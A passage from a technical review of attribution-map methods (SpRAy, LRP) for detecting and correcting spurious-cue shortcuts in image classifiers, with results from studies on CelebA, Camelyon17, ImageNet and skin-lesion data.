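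Lapuschkin and colleagues found SpRAy much less sensitive to its settings, but their case was much easier because a fifth of the horse photographs carried a distinct tag.

Delzer and Bender tried four automatic clustering methods on the spectral embedding, including $k$-means, and almost never got usable labels. They suspect the methods failed because the groups differed so much in size. This can happen with $k$-means because it aims to minimise the sum of squared distances to the cluster centres. For example, if 490 maps are spread evenly between 0 and 10 along one coordinate and another 10 maps lie at 14, separating the two true groups gives a sum of about 4,080. Cutting the majority in half and adding the 10 maps to the upper half gives only about 1,430, so $k$-means produces this division instead. DBSCAN, which joins points in dense regions and has no bias towards groups of similar size,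 occasionally gave acceptable results.

Drawing the clusters by hand in the ViRelAy viewer worked much better, but the result depended on which plot was used. UMAP separated the groups more sharply than t-SNE but tended to split the majority into several clusters, which could mislead someone who does not know how many strategies to expect. With t-SNE, the images often ranged from one value of the cue to the other without a clear boundary. Delzer and Bender found it most reliable to compare several plots.

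The appearance of the attribution maps did not indicate the right settings. On CelebA, maps that were easy to interpret often led to poor clusters, while rougher-looking maps of Squares led to good ones. Delzer and Bender conclude that maps need not be easy to interpret, as long as they are consistent within a group and differ from those in other groups.

Four layers, three ways of shrinking the maps, three numbers of eigenvectors and two kinds of plot already give 72 plots for each class. Someone who knows the cue can recognise the plot in which it separates the images, but someone who doesn't has no obvious reason to prefer that plot to the other 71. Delzer and Bender find it "questionable" whether a practitioner who did not know about the cue could repeat their results. Their label figures therefore show how well SpRAy can work for people who know what they are looking for, but are little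 guide to how often it would lead someone to an unknown cue.

### Results with larger groups

Delzer and Bender made the test severe to imitate medical projects with little data and a strong spurious correlation. They acknowledge that they used only one network architecture and one designated cue per dataset, and that drawing clusters by hand is subjective.

Chakraborty, Sletten and Kampffmeyer (2024) had much more success with automatic clustering in *ExMap*. They also used CelebA with blond hair as the label and gender as the cue, but they took the whole collection and started from a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. They computed LRP maps for the 19,867 validation images, which included 182 blond men, and clustered them with a method based on SpRAy. They then used the clusters as group labels and retrained the network's last layer on equal numbers of images from each group. Worst-group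 accuracy rose from 41.1% to 84.4%, compared with 86.9% using the true group labels.

Another of their experiments suggests that a minority group can be useful even when it is a very small share of the data. They coloured handwritten digits so that low digits usually had one colour and high digits another. Of the 10,000 validation images, only 45 in one class and 49 in the other broke this link. That is about 1% of each class, compared with 2% in Delzer and Bender's datasets. Worst group accuracy still rose from 39.6% to 72.5%, close to the 74.2% reached with true labels. However, the experiment had more minority images than Delzer and Bender's study, and colour is a simple cue.

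Worst group accuracy measures the quality of the clusters only indirectly, because retraining on data balanced in some other way might also help. The results also do little to show that attribution maps are necessary. An earlier method that clusters the network's activations reached 83.3% on CelebA with the same retraining, only 1.1 points less than clustering attribution maps. On Waterbirds, a benchmark in which the background is the cue, ordinary $k$-means worked as well as spectral clustering. This was an easy case for $k$-means, because the validation images in each class are evenly divided between backgrounds.

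### When a whole class has the same cue

Delzer and Bender illustrate SpRAy with a set of handwritten digits in which half of the zeros are red and all the other digits are white. The attribution maps of the zeros form two clusters, one for zeros that the network recognises by colour and one for those it recognises by shape. If all the zeros were red, the network could recognise them all by colour. Their maps would probably form a single cluster, with no eigengap to suggest a second strategy.

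SpRAy finds differences between maps, so it can miss a cue that all of them share. Lapuschkin and colleagues found that the eigenvalues for most PASCAL VOC classes suggested one well-connected group. This was true of their neural network's horse maps, and other evidence suggests that the network did rely on the horses. But the eigenvalues could look much the same if a network recognised every horse by a tag in the same corner, so the lack of an eigengap is not evidence that a model is sound.

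To guard against this, an inspector can look at maps from the largest cluster as well as from the small ones. Running the analysis on a second model with the same images can also help, since the second model may not have learned the cue.

Chakraborty and colleagues got better results by clustering the maps of all classes together than by clustering one class at a time. Clustering them together could show that two classes have very different maps, but it can still miss a Clever Hans strategy. If every horse picture has a tag and no other picture does, the clusters may match the classes, as they would for a model that recognises horses properly.

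The number of clusters can also be too high. Many clustering methods return as many groups as the user asks for, even if the maps don't fall into distinct groups. *Reliability Scores from Saliency Map Clusters for Improved Image-based Harvest-Readiness Prediction* (2023), for example, fixes the number at eight for pictures of cauliflowers. Such clusters may still help estimate how reliable a prediction is, but each one need not correspond to a separate strategy.

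### Position and scene

A single strategy can produce several clusters if the cue appears in different places, as the source tag did in portrait and landscape photographs of horses. With medical scans, aligning the maps can partly solve this problem. *Identifying Alzheimer's Disease Prediction Strategies of Convolutional Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) warps each relevance map to a standard brain template before clustering, so that the same coordinates refer to roughly the same region in every person. The study also clusters the original maps, so readers can check how much the alignment changes the groups. Ordinary photographs have no such template, but using attributions from inner layers can make position matter less.

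Clusters can also reflect the scene. Pictures taken in similar places tend to have similar colours and layouts, and some of this similarity can carry over into their attribution maps. Pictures of aeroplanes in flight, for example, might form a cluster because the model responds to the sky, or because the aeroplanes have similar shapes and positions. Editing the sky would help distinguish these explanations.

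*SAGE* (2026) shows that images can form groups that match a cue without any explanation of the classifier. It clusters the CLIP embeddings of the images in each class. Purity, the share of images that have the most common value of the cue in their cluster, was above 90% on Waterbirds and CelebA, but the match was weaker on MetaShift.

Part of this purity comes from the imbalance in the data. Putting each class in a single cluster would already give a purity of 86% for Waterbirds, based on the group sizes that Chakraborty and colleagues list. For CelebA, it would give only 58%, so the clusters there contain much more information about gender. But a cluster of attribution maps that all belong to pictures of men is not enough to show that the classifier uses gender, because the pictures may be similar enough to form a group whatever the classifier does.

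### Clusters as candidates for inspection

Lapuschkin and colleagues present SpRAy's clusters for a user to inspect, and they expect some of them to reflect valid features. For this purpose, a cluster only has to suggest a testable hypothesis, as the small cluster of aeroplane maps did for the padding, even if it misses some images with the cue. Delzer and Bender had a stricter requirement, a correct label for each image, and most correction methods did worse with SpRAy's labels than with the true ones.

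In some of its apparent failures, SpRAy may have found real shortcuts that nobody had planned, and it would be unfair to count those as errors. The black bar appeared only on healthy tissue, so the network could have learned to treat it as a sign of health. Similarly, Delzer and Bender think that background colour may have been correlated with blond hair in the photographs they selected. They also suspect that some of the Follicles groups reflect an unknown cue, although the clusters they saw in ViRelAy did seem to differ mainly in follicle size.

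But the maps with a black bar could look different just because that part of the picture has no tissue for the network to respond to. Adding the bar to pictures of cancerous tissue, and a patch of another colour for comparison, would help settle this. Delzer and Bender considered experiments with the unplanned features outside the scope of their study.

Even if the bar was a real shortcut, it drew attention away from the tint, which affected far more images. An inspector who only cropped out the bar would still have a network that relied on the hospital's colours. It would be safer to repeat the analysis after removing each cue and to inspect both classes, since the clusters for cancerous tissue did separate the two tints fairly well.

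## Comparing attribution maps before and after a model is revised

After confirming that a model relies on a spurious cue, a developer can revise the model and compute its attribution maps again. If the source tag on a horse photograph was bright in the old map and is dark in the new one, the revision seems to have worked. The strength of this evidence depends on how the developer compared the maps and how the revision changed the model.

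### Making a fair comparison

The developer should compare both models on the same images, including pictures with the cue, such as a tag on horse photos, and copies with it removed. The tagged pictures show whether relevance has moved away from the tag. The copies show whether the revision has changed anything else, such as how the model recognises horses without a tag. Both maps must also explain the same output and use the same attribution method and settings, because changing any of these can move relevance even if the model stays the same.

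The two maps need a shared colour scale. Suppose the brightest pixel on the tag has a relevance of 6 before the revision and 3 after it, while the brightest pixel on the horse has a relevance of 2 both times. If the developer scales each map to its own maximum, the tag has full intensity in both maps and the horse looks brighter in the second, which makes it seem to have become more important. On a shared scale, the tag fades by half and the horse stays the same.

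With enough pictures to choose from, a developer can nearly always find one on which the change looks impressive. It is safer to draw the examples at random from all the images with the cue, before computing the new maps, and to report a number for the whole set. A suitable number is the cue's share of the relevance,

$$s = \frac{\sum_{p \in \text{cue}} |R_p|}{\sum_p |R_p|}.$$

A region's share of the relevance is more informative than its total relevance because LRP relevances add up to the output score. If all the relevance is positive and a revision lowers the horse score from 10 to 5 and the tag's relevance from 6 to 3, the tag looks much weaker on a shared colour scale. But its share is still 60%, and the model has only become less confident.

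The share need not fall to zero. In the experiment by Clark and colleagues, a watermark typically received about twice as much relevance as expected from its area, even in networks for which it had carried no information. If the developer can train a comparable model on data without the spurious correlation, the share in that model is a better target.

Any further training changes a model's attribution maps, so Anders and colleagues compared some of their revised networks with a control network that had the same amount of extra training on unmodified data. They present the results mainly as difference maps, which subtract one model's relevance from the other's at every pixel. Red marks pixels that lost relevance, and blue marks pixels that gained it.

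### Penalising attributions

Right for the Right Reasons, a method from 2017, changes what the model is rewarded for during training. The developer marks the regions of each training image that should not matter, and the training objective penalises high attribution scores there. In a simple form, the objective is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{prediction}} + \lambda \sum_{p \in \text{marked}} A_p^2,$$

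where $A_p$ is the attribution of pixel $p$ and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. If $\lambda$ is 0.1 and a single marked pixel has an attribution of 3, the penalty is 0.9. Lowering the attribution to 1 reduces the penalty to 0.1.

This works for a tag in a corner, which someone can outline, but it helps little with a cue such as the tint of a tissue image, which covers the same pixels as the cells.

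### Removing the cue's direction

Class Artifact Compensation, which Anders and colleagues introduced, works with a concept activation vector instead of marked pixels. The projective version inserts a fixed step between two layers of the network:

$$h(a) = (I - vv^\top)\,a + vv^\top z$$

Here $a$ is an image's activation, $v$ is the concept activation vector scaled to length 1, and $z$ is the average activation of images without the cue. The step replaces the component of $a$ along $v$ with that of $z$ and leaves the rest of $a$ unchanged. For example, if $v = (0, 1)$ and $z = (1, 1)$, the activation $(3, 5)$ becomes $(3, 1)$. The first coordinate stays the same, and the second becomes the average for images without the cue.

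The result depends on $v$ pointing in the right direction. If the first coordinate represents the horse and the second represents the tag, but the estimated vector is $(0.6, 0.8)$, the same activation becomes $(0.36, 1.48)$. The projection then removes most of the evidence for the horse along with the tag. The projection also affects every image and class, including classes for which the feature is valid evidence.

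The augmentative version adds the cue instead of removing it. A developer can paste a watermark, for example, into training pictures of all classes. If the cue has no fixed appearance, the method shifts activations along $v$ towards those of images with the cue. The later layers then continue training. Since the cue now appears with every class, it no longer helps to tell the classes apart, so training favours other features.

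The right-reason version leaves the activations as they are and adds a penalty to the training objective:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RR}} = \left(\nabla_a [m \cdot f(a)] \cdot v\right)^2$$

The vector $f(a)$ contains the class scores, and $m$ gives each class a weight. The penalty is large if a small change along $v$ would strongly affect the weighted scores. With a gradient of $(2, 3)$ and $v = (0, 1)$, the penalty is $3^2 = 9$, because only the gradient's component along $v$ counts. Delzer and Bender point out that setting a class's weight to zero turns off the correction for that class, which the projective version cannot do.

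### Adding counterexamples

Counterfactual knowledge distillation changes the training data. It starts with a counterfactual, a slightly altered copy of an image that changes the model's prediction. In *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025) produce these copies with a diffusion model, a type of image generator, so that they still look like real pictures.

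For example, a classifier meant to recognise smiles might rely on how bold a watermark is. Starting from a picture of an unsmiling person with a faint watermark, the generator searches for a small change that makes the classifier predict "smiling", and may make the watermark bolder. A teacher compares the two pictures and sees that the person is still not smiling. The altered picture is added to the training data with its original label, "not smiling", and the classifier is retrained. This adds an example to a minority group, unsmiling people with a bold watermark, without anyone naming the cue or labelling the groups.

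The teacher can be a person, a more reliable model, or a program that checks which part of the picture changed. Bender and colleagues also use the teacher to measure feedback accuracy, the share of counterfactuals for which the teacher agrees that the class really changed. They compare this share before and after retraining. They consider it an advantage that the comparison does not use attribution maps, because such maps can miss a model's sensitivity to colour, scale or position and cannot highlight the absence of a feature.

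### Changed maps on ImageNet

Anders and colleagues first checked the augmentative method on their handwritten digits with a planted colour. When they coloured every test image, the accuracy of some of the original networks fell to as low as 10%. After fine-tuning with coloured images of all ten digits, the networks scored about 99% on a realistic test set and almost as well on the fully coloured one.

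They then applied the method to VGG-16 and several of the ImageNet cues they had found by clustering. For the carton class, the revised network gave less relevance to the watermark of Chinese characters across the picture. The control network gave more relevance to the watermark and less to the cartons. Consistent with the maps, the revised network was clearly more accurate than the control when every validation picture had the watermark.

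For garbage trucks, the revised network also gave consistently less relevance to the watermark, while the control's changes were scattered over edges throughout the picture. But accuracy on watermarked pictures improved very slightly at best, because the watermark had hardly lowered it. Judging by the maps alone, someone could have thought the two revisions equally useful.

The maps were sometimes more informative than the accuracy test. For cues that are hard to paste into pictures, Anders and colleagues fine-tuned the network with a concept activation vector, then tested it by adding the same vector to the activations of every validation picture. The revised networks far outperformed the controls for all four cues examined. For ocarinas, however, the maps showed that relevance did not fall across the whole colourful pattern, which the vector had probably not fully captured. The accuracy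 test could not reveal this because it used the same vector.

Tests of the projective method have the same weakness. If a test adds 4 along $v$ to the activation $(3, 1)$, the result is $(3, 5)$, and the projection turns it back into $(3, 1)$ whatever $v$ represents. For the mannequin heads in the stole class, the projection raised the average normalised score of the correct class from 0.48 to 0.87, close to its original 0.91. This recovery shows that the projection removes the vector, but it doesn't show that the vector represents mannequin heads. Anders and colleagues acknowledge the problem and use attribution maps of unaltered pictures to check what the projection removes.

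The maps showed that the projection's effect depended on the layer where it was applied. For the outline of the laptop lid, the projection was precise at an intermediate layer, but at a later one it also removed relevance from the images printed on the lid. For swimming trunks, the later layer worked better, with relevance decreasing on the men's upper bodies and increasing on the trunks.

The projection at the later layer failed for the rounded corners in some stole pictures. It mainly removed relevance from the blue stole, and relevance on the corners increased. The vector had probably captured both, since the corners appear only with that stole. Anders and colleagues add that the apparent increase is harder to interpret because they scaled these maps by their largest absolute value.

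### Skin lesions and faces

In the skin lesion photographs, colourful plasters appear only beside benign naevi. Anders and colleagues added the vector for the plasters to the activations at an intermediate layer, which lowered the average probability of the correct class from 0.97 to 0.30. The projection restored it to 0.96. The recovery was just as good at a later layer.

In the maps for example photographs of naevi with plasters, projecting at the later layer lowered the relevance of the plasters and raised that of the naevi. Projecting at the earlier layer often lowered the relevance of the naevi too. A developer who used only these probabilities would have had little reason to prefer the later layer.

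Adding the vector at the input lowered the probability of the naevus class, so the vector did not represent a feature of naevi there. The projection still raised the average probability of the correct class from 0.38 to 0.83, because it reversed the drop the test had caused.

None of this measures how often the revised network misses a cancer beside a plaster, which is the danger that matters to patients. The collection has no such photographs, so a developer would have to add plasters to pictures of malignant lesions and count how many the network misses.

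The repair worked less well for shirt collars, which the face classifier used as evidence for "male". At the later layer, the projection overcorrected. Adding the collar vector had raised the average probability of "male" from 0.51 to 0.94, and the projection lowered it to 0.40. In pictures of men, the relevance of collars decreased, but so did the relevance of uncovered ears. In pictures of women, the relevance of collars did not reliably decrease, and in one example it increased.

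At that layer, the projection corrected 8.4% of the misclassified men and 3.1% of the misclassified women, but it also made the classifier misclassify 0.4% of the men and 0.9% of the women it had classified correctly. The original classifier was about 94% accurate, so the smaller percentages applied to far more pictures, and overall accuracy fell.

The test pictures came from the same collection as the training pictures, so collars helped the original classifier on both. Anders and colleagues explain that successfully removing a helpful cue should lower measured accuracy, which makes it difficult to tell a repaired model from one that the revision merely damaged.

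### Whether a changed map is evidence of a repair

A model that no longer uses a source tag should generally give it less relevance, so a drop in the tag's relevance after the revision supports the claim of a repair. If the tag stays as bright as before, the developer has good reason to doubt that the revision worked. The maps can also show unintended harm, such as the lost relevance on the naevi.

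The evidence is weaker if the revision used attributions as its training target. With Right for the Right Reasons, low attribution in the marked corner shows that training reduced the penalty, but it is no longer an independent sign that the model's behaviour has changed. Anders and colleagues note that attribution maps can change while a model's predictions stay the same, and conclude that penalising attributions is not guaranteed to correct how the model uses its inputs.

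How far this objection applies depends on the revision.

| Revision | What the developer supplies | Direct effect on attributions |
|---|---|---|
| Right for the Right Reasons | Marked regions | Penalises attribution in those regions |
| Projective compensation | Images labelled for the cue | Blocks attribution along one direction |
| Right-reason compensation | Images labelled for the cue | Penalises the gradient along one direction |
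| Augmentative compensation | Images labelled for the cue, or a copy of the cue | None |
| Counterfactual knowledge distillation | A teacher | None |

Projective compensation is an intermediate case. In the example with two coordinates, the later layers always receive a second coordinate of 1, so that coordinate cannot contribute to any difference between images. If the network had been using it, the map must change. But the developer does not choose which pixels lose relevance, so if those pixels lie on the plasters, this is evidence that $v$ represents plasters.

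Augmentative compensation and counterfactual knowledge distillation do not optimise the maps, so a change in the maps is stronger evidence that the network has learned something different. Even then, the developer has to measure the change in behaviour separately. For Right for the Right Reasons, it would help to compute the maps with a different method from the one used in training, but two attribution methods can miss the same things. Testing the model on images in which the cue is no longer correlated with the label avoids this problem.

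### Accuracy after the revision

Delzer and Bender ran this kind of test on their five datasets with known cues. They applied each correction method to the same biased networks and measured average group accuracy. They ran the methods that need to know which images contain the cue once with the true labels and, where the clusters were good enough, again with labels from SpRAy. All figures in the table are percentages, with results for true labels before the slash and results for SpRAy labels after it.

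| Dataset and version | Uncorrected | Projective compensation | Right-reason compensation | Counterfactual distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 | 78.6 / 76.1 | 79.6 / 86.8 | 94.5 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 | 85.2 / 76.2 | 92.4 / 90.4 | 91.5 |
| CelebA Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 | 65.9 / 64.6 | 68.7 / 57.0 | 79.6 |
| CelebA Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 | 65.6 / – | 80.5 / – | 86.6 |
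| CelebA Blond, symmetric | 72.7 | 74.4 / – | 74.5 / – | 79.1 |
| CelebA Blond, asymmetric | 76.2 | 77.1 / – | 78.6 / – | 87.2 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3 | 72.1 / – | 81.3 / – | 78.7 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 | 81.5 / 76.5 | 75.1 / 75.8 | 75.4 |
| Follicles | 72.5 | 76.6 / 78.3 | 79.8 / 68.8 | 83.9 |

On symmetric CelebA Smiling, right-reason compensation raised average group accuracy from 51.3% to 68.7% with true group labels, but only to 57.0% with SpRAy labels. Counterfactual distillation, which needs no group labels, reached 79.6%. Its worst group accuracy rose from 7.3% to 51.2%, so even after the most successful revision, the network did little better than guessing on that group.

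SpRAy labelled this dataset poorly. Delzer and Bender found that errors in the validation labels, rather than a faulty concept activation vector, led them to choose a worse network. They had tried many settings and kept the network with the best average group accuracy on the validation images. Among the 20 highest-ranked networks trained with SpRAy labels, one would have done about as well on the test set as the network they chose with true labels, so the training labels were good enough for an effective correction.

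The validation set would have been a poor guide even with perfect labels. It had only two images from each minority group, so one image could change a minority group's accuracy by 50 percentage points and the average over the four groups by 12.5. On symmetric Squares, right-reason compensation reached 86.8% with SpRAy's labels and 79.6% with the true ones, although the two sets were nearly identical. Differences of a few points between methods therefore mean little, especially since Delzer and Bender corrected only one network for each version of a dataset.

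Counterfactual distillation had the highest average in six of the nine cases, but on asymmetric Camelyon17 its average stayed at 75.4% and its worst group accuracy fell from 42.1% to 36.2%. Some counterfactuals changed the cells and others mainly changed the colour, as intended, and Delzer and Bender could not find out what had gone wrong. They point out that it takes a pathologist to judge whether an altered tissue image is realistic and which label it should have.

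The method's advantage also depended on a very good teacher. Delzer and Bender used a network to stand in for a human expert, who would have had to judge about 4,000 counterfactuals in most of the datasets, four for each of the 1,000 images. The network was trained on a version of the data with equal numbers of images in every group. A developer with such data could train a reliable classifier directly.

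Squares allowed a more complete before-and-after comparison than attribution maps can give. Its pictures vary mainly in the brightness of the small square and of the background, so Delzer and Bender could plot the network's prediction for every combination of the two. For the network trained on the symmetric version, the prediction depended almost entirely on the background before correction and almost entirely on the square after counterfactual distillation. Projective compensation moved the decision boundary only part of the way, which fits its lower accuracy.

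### Removing the cue from the training data

A revised network can lose its reliance on a cue while the training data still contain it, so the next network trained on the same data may learn the cue again. *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries* therefore uses attributions to clean the data. Its method, DictXAI, describes each image as a sum of patterns from a dictionary:

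$$x = \sum_{j=1}^{K} \alpha_j d_j + d_0$$

Each $d_j$ is a small image, such as a short pen stroke, and $\alpha_j$ is how much of it the picture contains. Most $\alpha_j$ are zero. The remainder $d_0$ contains whatever the dictionary cannot reproduce, so the sum equals the original image and the model's prediction does not change.

DictXAI then divides the relevance of each pixel among the patterns that produced it:

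$$R_j = \sum_i \frac{[\alpha_j d_j]_i}{x_i}\, R_i$$

If a stripe contributes 3 and a pen stroke contributes 1 to a pixel's value of 4, and the pixel's relevance is 8, the method assigns 6 to the stripe and 2 to the stroke. Adding these amounts over all pixels gives each pattern's relevance. The method can therefore separate a watermark from a digit even where they overlap, unlike a map of pixels.

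The researchers tested the method on handwritten digits by adding a watermark to every training image of a six. They used three kinds of watermark: a horizontal stripe, a dotted line whose position varied, and a small signature in the bottom right corner. After training five networks on each version, they ranked the patterns by how much of their relevance overlapped with the watermark, removed the highest-ranked ones from the training images, and trained again. The test images still had watermarks, but now spread evenly over all ten digits.

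Compared with networks retrained on clean images, DictXAI's peak accuracy was within 0.7 percentage points for the stripe, equal for the dotted line, and within 0.2 points for the signature. The table shows how much the researchers had to remove to reach peak accuracy with DictXAI and with ordinary LRP, which removes single pixels.

| Watermark | Dictionary patterns removed | Pixels removed with LRP |
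|---|---|---|
| Horizontal stripe | 2.8% | 7.5% |
| Dotted line | 5.8% | 9.6% |
| Signature | 1.0% | 5.7% |

Four other methods, which remove square patches, waves or wavelets, did no better on the stripe and the dotted line than the original networks trained on the contaminated data.

The paper also compares maps before and after retraining for an image of a six with the stripe, following much of the protocol for a fair comparison. All the maps use the same version of LRP and a shared colour scale. Each is an average over five networks, and every method removed about 5% of its own elements. Reliance on the stripe was no longer visible after cleaning with DictXAI. It remained visible after cleaning with each of the other methods, though cleaning with LRP reduced it. The comparison shows a single example and does not quantify the stripe's share of the relevance.

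These maps are better evidence than maps from a network trained to have low attribution on the stripe, because the new networks trained on the cleaned images without any penalty on their maps, even though the researchers used attributions to decide what to delete from the data. The maps are also consistent with the networks' accuracy on test images in which the watermark no longer predicted the digit.

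The experiment relied on two things a developer might not have. The first was a mask showing exactly where the watermark was, so the result doesn't show whether the method can discover an unknown cue. The second was a test set with evenly spread watermarks, which the researchers used to find the peak accuracies by testing many amounts of removal. Without such a test set, a developer would not know whether to remove 1% of the patterns or 6%, and removing too many could erase parts of the digits.
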